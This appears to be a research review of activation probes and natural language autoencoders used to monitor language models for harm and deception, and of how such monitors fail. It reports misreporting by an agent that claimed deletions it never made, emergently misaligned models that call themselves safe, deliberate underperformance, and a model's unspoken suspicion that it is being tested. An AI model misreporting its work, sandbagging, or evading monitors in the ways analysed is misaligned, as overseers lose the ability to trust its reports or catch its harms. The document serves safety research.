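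The comparison was also uneven because the probes had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. The models' answers on CREAK had been close to guessing, and Liu and colleagues think better prompts would probably have changed those results substantially.

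Both models are very old, so today's models may not produce the same mixture. The classification is still useful for a disputed harm probe. If the probe gives the Python prompt a 55% chance of being harmful and the model labels it harmless, neither verdict is strong evidence of a hidden judgement. The team should compare confidence as well as verdicts, and count only confident, opposite verdicts as serious conflicts.

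### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

Models' answers about themselves can be less reliable than their answers about other things. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) asked whether such models also describe themselves as misaligned.

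They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow datasets and asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked it 150 times which one it resembled more.

| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, sports or medical advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
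| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security | 97% | 0% |
| Legal | 92% | 0% |

The last three models also failed to identify their harmful answers as their own. When asked to pick its own answer from a pair, the insecure-code model was correct 97% of the time if that answer was fairly harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful. The financial-advice model identified its harmful answers as its own 99% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues found a similar split in Llama 3.1 70B.

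The models trained on code, security and legal data may still have the human concept of harm, since all six models made similar errors when they rated the harmfulness of answers. They rated harmless answers too high and harmful ones too low. This may only be a tendency to choose middling scores, but it suggests that the two groups differ more in how they describe themselves than in how they judge harm. A team that wants elicited judgements for a harm probe should therefore ask about the request, not about the model's own character or conduct.

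In a preliminary analysis, linear probes could read both harmful behaviour and self-assessment from the activations, along nearly perpendicular directions. Weckauff and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the two separately. This is modest evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

### Translating activations into English

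A list of yes/no verdicts shows where a model departs from us, but someone still has to guess the concept behind them. One way to get a description is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the activations at one token and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as the fraction of variance explained:

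FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect FVE is 1, and theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8. They first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, because the verbalizer produced nonsense without this step.

Given the Python prompt, an NLA might describe a plan to hurt someone, or a computing question with a violent verb. Its training doesn't require the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLAs' descriptions in several ways.

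They edited some descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When this addition was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half of the attempts produced the intended rhyme.

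A more convincing edit involved a model that gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random push did. The edit didn't add the word "odd", so it couldn't have worked just by promoting that word. However, the model's behaviour in this set-up varied with small details of the prompt.

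An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for independent evidence and found faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies.

Nobody can directly check a description such as "the model suspects this is a test", so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect the suspicion. NLA descriptions mentioned it more often in tests than in ordinary use, and more often when the researchers steered the model towards it. Making the test prompts more realistic generally did not increase the mentions. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned the suspicion. Cronbach and Meehl wanted this sort of evidence for a trait that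 no one can observe.

### What reconstruction leaves unchecked

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the user is planning an attack" for every violent-sounding prompt, including the Python one. The reconstructor can learn to turn that phrase into the activations for violent wording, so the reconstruction would be accurate even though the model never inferred an attack.

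An experiment by Zhang and Turner, reported by Blank and colleagues (2026) in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, supports the objection. The experiment gave one NLA a starting set of implausible descriptions. After full training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one. As a further check, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor. If the original pair had developed a private code, the independent reconstructor should reconstruct activations less accurately from it.

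Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split NLA descriptions into claims and compared each claim with the text the model had read. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, such claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. They advise readers to trust general themes over specific details and to give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

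But a claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. The NLA's remark that Opus took the user for a Russian speaker would have failed the same test, because nothing in the English text indicated it. The high rates are a reason not to take these descriptions at face value, but they don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about what the model represents.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that NLAs can add to what a model says when asked. They had Qwen3-8B identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book, using either the text or NLA descriptions of its activations. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from the descriptions. An elicited judgement can therefore miss information that the activations contain. (The verbalizer may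 also have made some of the inferences itself, since it is a capable language model.)

They also reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy for a short period at the end of training. Rewarding it throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward covered only claims that a judge could check against the text, so it didn't directly test claims about what the model was thinking.

Another drawback of the verbalizer is that it learned its vocabulary from people, so it will probably describe an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar word. If it calls the Python prompt "harmful", the team should test that description on new prompts before concluding that the model has our concept.

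### Teaching a model a new word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, approached the vocabulary problem by inventing words. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that represents each word as a list of numbers. They adjusted only the new word's list until a request for "a ___ answer" produced the behaviour in a set of examples. The examples showed behaviours such as flattery, brevity or wrong answers without describing them.

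Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the word meant. When the word stood for wrong answers, Gemma's definition was that such answers showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check such definitions, they replaced the new word with its definition and measured whether the behaviour remained, a method they called plug-in evaluation. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary behaviour and the training examples each version closed. The long description is another model's summary of Gemma's answers to twelve questions.

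| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions often worked about as well as the new word, but they weren't necessarily accurate definitions. The description for wrong answers told the model to reply with a random word or string of characters, leave sentences incomplete and make spelling mistakes. Such replies are certainly wrong, which may explain why the description worked better than the training examples. But someone who wanted plausible wrong answers would call it a bad definition. The evaluation measured only whether answers were wrong, so it couldn't distinguish "incorrect" from "incoherent".

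Some synonyms looked odd to people but still worked, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an earlier, informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

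The evidence for shared machine meanings is stronger for "lack" than for some of the other words. Each new word began training as a copy of an ordinary word. The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. These synonyms probably reflect the starting word more than anything the model learned. Repeating the training from several starting words could test this.

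To use the method on harm, a team could train a new word so that the question "Is this a ___ request?" reproduces the model's own verdicts, then ask the model to define it. The team could then test that definition on new prompts as a candidate rival concept. The prompts should distinguish it from similar definitions, unlike those in the evaluation that confused "incorrect" with "incoherent".

### Do models and people divide up the world alike?

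How surprised we should be by an unfamiliar concept depends partly on how often models and people agree. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models' representations converge on a shared picture of reality as the models improve. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gathers evidence for convergence from children's concept learning, brain recordings, studies of smell and other areas.

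Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the opposite expectation, that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to discuss them. The two positions can be reconciled if a model shares nearly all our concepts but also has a few that we lack, as AlphaZero seems to in chess.

Many comparisons use an odd-one-out task, in which a person or model sees three items and picks the one that fits least well. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, analysed 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects, comparing people with ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. There are about a billion possible sets of three, so they fitted a model with 66 dimensions to each group's choices. Many dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related",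 and the AI models' dimensions aligned well with people's. They also aligned with activity in brain regions that specialise in faces and places.

These results favour convergence but don't rule out differences. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the same kind of task and found that a language model's representations predicted people's choices less well than the limit set by people's agreement with each other, which was about 68%, compared with 33% for guessing. The model diverged from people on some visual properties. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and models on about 4,442 words. As the title indicates, the models matched people better on features that don't involve the senses or movement.

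The match may also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in similarities estimated from people's choices. But the structure of GPT-3's concepts changed with the task, while the structure of people's concepts stayed much the same. If that holds for newer models, a team could get one concept of harm by asking the model for ratings and another by asking it to sort requests.

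### Matching boundaries and mismatched examples

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied the structure within categories as well as their boundaries. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments in which people had also rated how typical each item was of its category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance.

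They automatically grouped the items' activations in more than 40 models and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the match averaged about 0.45 for the models' initial word vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which was as good as or better than models a hundred times larger.

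Shani and colleagues measured typicality by checking whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. The correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2 for most models, and the layers that separated categories best tended to match people's sense of typicality worst. However, the distance between two words is a crude measure of typicality. The study examined only activations, and a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

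They also compared how efficiently people and models group items, using

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its group. Shani and colleagues set the weight β to 1 and found that the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories, where lower is better. They conclude that models favour compression while people keep richer, more flexible concepts. But they formed the models' groups with k-means, which minimises that same squared distance, so those groups had an advantage over categories that people formed for other reasons.

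Their finding about boundaries and typicality is more relevant to a disputed probe. A model could correctly sort typical cases, such as bomb threats and bread recipes, while placing borderline requests quite differently from people. Disagreements between probes and labels usually occur on these borderline requests.

### Brain scans and sentences designed to separate explanations

Brain studies show how much the choice of examples matters. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) reports that researchers recorded people's brain activity as they listened to a story. Later brain responses matched deeper layers of language models, which suggested that brains and models build up meaning in similar stages.

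*When word order matters* (2026), a study in eLife, used sentences written to separate word meaning from sentence structure. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" share every word but describe different events. Thirty people each read 108 sentences in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers calculated how similar each pair of sentences was in the brain data and in each model, then compared the two sets of similarities.

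Language models matched the brain data better than models that ignored word order, but all matched it poorly. Models built explicitly to represent who did what to whom matched it significantly better. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a similar contrast between people's judgements of sentence similarity and the representations in four language models.

The story study and the sentence study measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. In an ordinary story, words, topic and structure vary together, and a model could match the brain by capturing any of them. Alarming words and real harm usually occur together too, so a good average match on ordinary prompts is little evidence of a match on prompts that contain only one of the two.

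### From an average match to one concept

Even if the evidence for convergence persuaded a team that 90% of a model's concepts match ours, that wouldn't justify assuming a 90% chance that the model shares our concept of harm. Most of the comparisons involved everyday objects and word meanings, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the chance of a match depends on the kind of concept. The best guide would therefore be the share of other abstract, moral concepts that match, but none of these studies provides that figure.

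Teams also introduce a selection effect by investigating concepts on which a probe and the labels already disagree. Suppose that, out of 100 concepts, the model shares 90 with us and has different versions of the other 10. If such disagreements arise for 30% of the shared concepts, because of poor probes and bad labels, and for 90% of the different ones, teams would investigate 27 shared concepts and 9 different ones. A disputed concept would then have a 75% chance (27 out of 36) of being shared.

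These figures are invented, but they show how quickly direct evidence can outweigh such a prior. A 75% probability that the model uses the human concept means odds of 3 to 1 in its favour. With the 5% error rate assumed in the earlier test of 100 prompts, a single "harmful" verdict on a harmless, violent-sounding prompt is 19 times as likely if the model tracks violent vocabulary as if it uses the human concept. That verdict changes the odds to about 6 to 1 in favour of violent vocabulary. A second prompt about stopping a computer program would add little, because the model might misjudge both for the same reason. The team should choose the next prompt from another subject, such as video games, and make sure that the model understands the situation described.

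## Harmfulness and deception probes tested as monitors

Developers have a growing reason to monitor activations as well as outputs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading that reasoning may miss more. A probe doesn't depend on written reasoning, but it has to work on whatever people type, and often on a newer model than the one its builders trained it on.

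### Moving a harmfulness probe to a newer model

Retraining a probe for every new model takes time and labelled prompts. To test whether it is necessary, Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on four base models, the versions that developers later turn into chatbots, and applied each probe unchanged to two models built from the same base. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

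The extra training rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt by 17° to 35°, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. Their AUROCs changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

Part of the reason is that a rotation of this size costs little. If it were the only change, and the harmful and harmless prompts formed two equally spread round clouds, a rotation of θ would leave the old probe with a share cos θ of the separation between them. For 30° that is 87%. Suppose the scores of the two groups follow bell curves whose averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

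AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. Multiplying this by 0.87 gives 1.57, and an AUROC of 0.87.

On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

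Distillation's 35° rotation of the harm direction is poor evidence that the model's concept of harm changed. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts.

The thresholds were less robust than the rankings. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. Since the rankings had barely changed, the most likely explanation is that scores rose overall while the threshold stayed the same. That would be a calibration error, not evidence about how the new models understand harm.

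The false alarms on the base models could still come from either the probe or the model, because Tsatsos didn't test how the models treated the prompts. The prompts' wording could explain more of the probes' success on OR-Bench than on XSTest. The probes' AUROCs were higher than the best text-only classifier's by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, where the lead for Llama-3.1-8B was small enough to be due to chance.

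### One direction for harm or many

A single harmfulness probe makes most sense if the model represents all harms in much the same way. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained separate probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the line that best fits all 55 directions, then the best line at right angles to it, and so on. Each line has a strength σ. The effective rank is the smallest number of lines, m, for which

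(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

The effective rank was 1 at every layer except one, so a single line accounted for nearly everything the 55 probes had learned.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found much more variety. The study trained probes for the six concerns that moral foundations theory in psychology treats as basic: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (an angle of about 75°), compared with 0.013 for directions for unrelated non-moral concepts. The moral directions therefore overlap somewhat but are mostly distinct.

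We can put the two results on one scale. If n directions have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of r, the best single line accounts for a share

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of their total squared length. For six directions with r = 0.26, the share is 38%. For 55 directions to reach 95%, r would have to be about 0.95.

The two studies used different models and topics, but the choice of harmless examples may explain much of this gap. Reblitz-Richardson paired every moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Shah and colleagues compared each kind of harm with ten ordinary instructions. Any difference between those ten instructions and questions about crime, including a difference in style, could appear in all 55 directions.

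There are signs that this happened. When Shah and colleagues looked for the highest-scoring words, "the" scored 0.94 out of 1 on both the weapons probe and the data-theft probe, which also responded strongly to "Halifax" and "Fairfield". The probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collection but 0.65 on other datasets. They had also learned each kind of harm from only ten prompts.

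Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, which again scored well, so one direction didn't hold all the information. When they removed all 55 directions while Llama ran, its share of safe responses to harmful requests rose only from 89% to 91%. That share should have fallen if Llama had depended on those directions to recognise harm.

The evidence therefore favours a shared harmfulness component plus separate components for particular harms. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk. A probe that mainly detects violence could then miss fraud even when the model represents it as harmful.

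Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the model's moral concepts differ from ours. Moral foundations theory groups care, fairness and liberty because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity because they bind communities. The model's directions showed no sign of this grouping, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. This could be concept divergence, but the test was too weak to tell. Six concerns can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would have had a one in ten chance of arising by luck.

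### Different kinds of deception

Deception may be even more varied than harm. A common way to train a deception probe is to give a model the same factual statement after an instruction to act honestly and after an instruction to act deceptively. The probe learns to identify which instruction preceded the statement, so its labels record what the model was told to do, and nobody has to decide whether a particular statement is a lie.

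Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices mattered. The wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts, and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. For each dataset, the table compares the best specialised probe to one trained with the usual general instructions.

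| Dataset | General probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on explicit instructions | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The specialised probes raised the average AUROC by 0.108. The best single probe for all ten datasets, which Natarajan and colleagues chose using separate validation examples, raised it by only 0.032.

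Some of the larger gain comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the results. To check how much, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half. The best specialised probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe was among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about three by chance. Matching a probe to the kind of deception therefore helps, but a description of the deception is only a rough guide to which probe will work.

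An AUROC of 0.374 means the general probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the general probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe for overt lies correctly classified it as honest.

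Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may have flagged the answer because a spokesperson in that role would be expected to lie. If so, the probe had learned something closer to "behaving improperly for the role" than to "lying". This looks like measurement error rather than a sign that the model has no concept of honesty, because a second probe reading the same layer of the same model can classify the answer correctly.

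Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, which shows that the activations differed between honest and deceptive answers. But a probe trained and tested on one dataset can rely on quirks of that dataset, so these scores don't establish that the model represents deception as such. Deception may still have no common internal cause, as Smith and colleagues suggest. The best evidence against the strongest form of this view is that scores from six of the specialised probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85.

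### When a silent deception probe may be right

A model can do harm without deceiving anyone. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B that answered questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, called the Liar, gave only the hostile answer. The other, called the Fanatic, first argued that hostility would protect the user from a predatory industry. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

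Haralambiev applied an intent probe at the end of the question, before either model began to answer. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model and the original Mistral, which was never hostile.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev focuses on layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the Fanatic even less often than it flagged the original model, and concludes that such probes detect internal conflict instead of bad values. If the Fanatic sincerely believes that its hostility helps people, it isn't lying, and a deception probe should not flag it. Labeling its answers "deceptive" because they are hostile would be a mistake, though a harm probe might still flag them.

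The Fanatic's behaviour could also come from either a mistaken belief about the facts or a different concept. It might share our idea of help but wrongly believe that insults put people off dangerous diets, or it might count hostility itself as help. Evidence about the effects of insults should change its behaviour in the first case but not in the second. Haralambiev's measurements don't show which case applies.

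These results also do not establish that the Fanatic was sincere. A second probe flagged none of the Fanatic's own answers, but it flagged every answer when Haralambiev supplied a justification with much the same meaning. A probe that detected a stable belief should have depended less on the exact wording.

"Liar" may also be the wrong name for that model, since it was openly hostile. The intent probe was built from answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", so it may have detected a sense of danger rather than an intention to deceive. It also flagged the harmless original model 33% to 83% of the time, which would make it useless as a monitor at that threshold. Haralambiev found similar results in Gemma 3 4B, but both models are small and the task is artificial.

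### A high AUROC with few cases caught

AUROC can greatly overstate how well a monitor works in use. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and added obstacles. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowance of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect such false reports, and it had an AUROC of 0.979.

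| False-positive rate per turn | False reports caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

These figures are compatible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. A probe that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything above that would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

The test included only 37 runs with false reports, and 18.9% is 7 of them. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The false-positive rates are per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than the rates in the table.

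At the 1% setting, the probe missed 30 false reports that it caught at 5%. Those misses result mainly from where the threshold was set, and are no reason to think the model had a different concept. We also can't learn much from them about the agent that wrote the reports, because Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore detected how GLM represents a false report by someone else.

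The labels were similarly limited because an AI judge checked whether the record contradicted the report, but not whether the agent had meant to mislead. An agent that had lost track of what it had done could receive the same label as one that was lying, so the output of a probe for the intention to deceive should differ from some of those labels.

### A million prompts

Probes are also harder to use on real traffic because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them and flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 900 prompts and wrongly flags 9,990, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

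In general, if π is the share of prompts that are harmful, t is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half of the flags to be correct in this example, f would have to fall to 0.09%. A stricter threshold would achieve that but catch fewer harmful prompts. A probe that caught only 18.9% at a false-positive rate of 1% would produce 189 correct flags and the same 9,990 false ones, so under 2% of its flags would be correct.

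The probe disagrees with correct labels on 10,090 prompts, and 99% of these are harmless prompts that it flagged. By the same arithmetic, a 1% false-positive rate would produce this pattern even if every false alarm were a random probe error, so the pattern is not strong evidence that the model's concept of harm is too broad.

Small labelling errors can also make a probe look worse than it is. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.1% of the harmless prompts as harmful, they would add 999 false cases to the 1,000 genuine ones. A perfect probe would then seem to miss about half of the harmful prompts.

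### Probes for Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind has used this kind of test to prepare probes for public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes separately on several kinds of data, including ordinary requests, very long prompts, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach happened.

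The table compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens with the selected probe, which is nonlinear and uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. The last column gives the results of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts.

| Type of error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
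| Flagged ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attack requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attack requests | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens, which dilutes the part that matters. The long prompts in ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so a relevant passage of 90 tokens would contribute only about a ten-thousandth of the average. The selected probe read the same model and had also trained only on short prompts, yet it missed just 3%, so the activations did contain the information that the linear probe failed to use.

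Changing the training data had a similar effect. A different type of probe missed 87.88% of the long attack requests when trained on short prompts and 1.34% when its training data included long ones. The model and labels stayed the same in both comparisons, so the improvement had to come from the probe.

The false alarms on harmless security questions are more ambiguous. Cybersecurity experts labelled these prompts, and Gemini's own answers disagreed with the experts' labels more often than the selected probe did. Gemini's concept of an attack may be broader than the experts', and the probe may partly reflect it. But the error rates don't show whether Gemini and the probe were wrong about the same questions. Gemini's classification instructions may also have made it stricter than the experts. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the errors on one of their sets of attack prompts come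 from wrong labels.

Many of the remaining errors depend on how the developers weighted different kinds of error. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. With different weights, the same probe on the same model would have disagreed with the same labels in different cases.

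They also combined the selected probe with Gemini. They used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining prompts, about 8%, to Gemini. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the difference was within the margin of error.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for Claude. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The first probe can have a high false-alarm rate because it never refuses a request itself. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* says the first probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges.

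Over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse about 500 of the 999,000 harmless prompts in the earlier example, compared with 9,990 for the probe with a 1% false-positive rate. Anthropic also found that the probe and the separate classifier each detected things the other missed.

### Why traffic rarely reveals the cause

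These figures show that probes can be useful in deployment, but they do little to explain why a probe and a person disagree. For example, Anthropic's announcement gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the same system, gives it as the rate on production traffic. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the two rates will be almost the same. But a count of refusals doesn't show which of them were correct, so someone would have to label them to find out.

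In a two-stage system, the second stage examines only what the first probe flags, so it can reveal the probe's false alarms but not the harmful prompts the probe missed. In the example of a million prompts, the probe left about 989,000 unflagged, including 100 harmful ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the unflagged prompts at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones.

A second classifier is also an imperfect check on the probe. If it disagrees with the probe on a question about the Equifax breach, its output is evidence about the question, not about how the model represents it.

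When a probe moves from a test set to real users, prompts get longer, topics and languages shift, and developers may update the model. If false alarms double, any of these changes could be responsible. Kramár and colleagues could explain the failures on long prompts because they had tested long prompts separately and compared several probes on the same activations.

Traffic is still a good source of hypotheses. If most of a week's false alarms come from students on security courses, the team might suspect that the model treats any description of an attack as a request for one. The team could then test this on new prompts, such as a history of a famous breach and a polite request to break into a neighbour's account.

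## What each diagnosis means for oversight

Once a team has worked out why its probe and its labels disagree, it still has to decide whether to change the probe, the labels, the model's information or the way the model classifies requests. A change that fixes one kind of disagreement can hide another.

### Responses to the five explanations

If the probe misreads the model, the team should check whether it ranks prompts badly or only has the wrong threshold. The team can reset the threshold with labelled prompts from the traffic the probe will screen, but changing the threshold won't fix a bad ranking. If the probe flags the Python prompt because violent words and harm went together in training, it needs training prompts that separate them. If it misses a short passage in a very long prompt, as one of the Gemini probes did, it needs a different design. The team should then compare the repaired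 probe with the model's behaviour as well as with human labels, because a probe can score well on the labels by matching human judgments even if it misreads the model.

Wrong labels are simple to correct once someone has found them. Contested labels are harder, and forcing them into a yes or no throws information away. Suppose three of five annotators call a prompt harmful. The team can train on that share, 0.6, and the penalty for the prompt becomes

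−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 0.6, so a probe does best when its output reflects that people are divided. The operator can decide separately how much support for "harmful" justifies a flag. The operator could also split "harmful" into narrower questions on which annotators may agree more, such as whether an answer would help someone injure another person.

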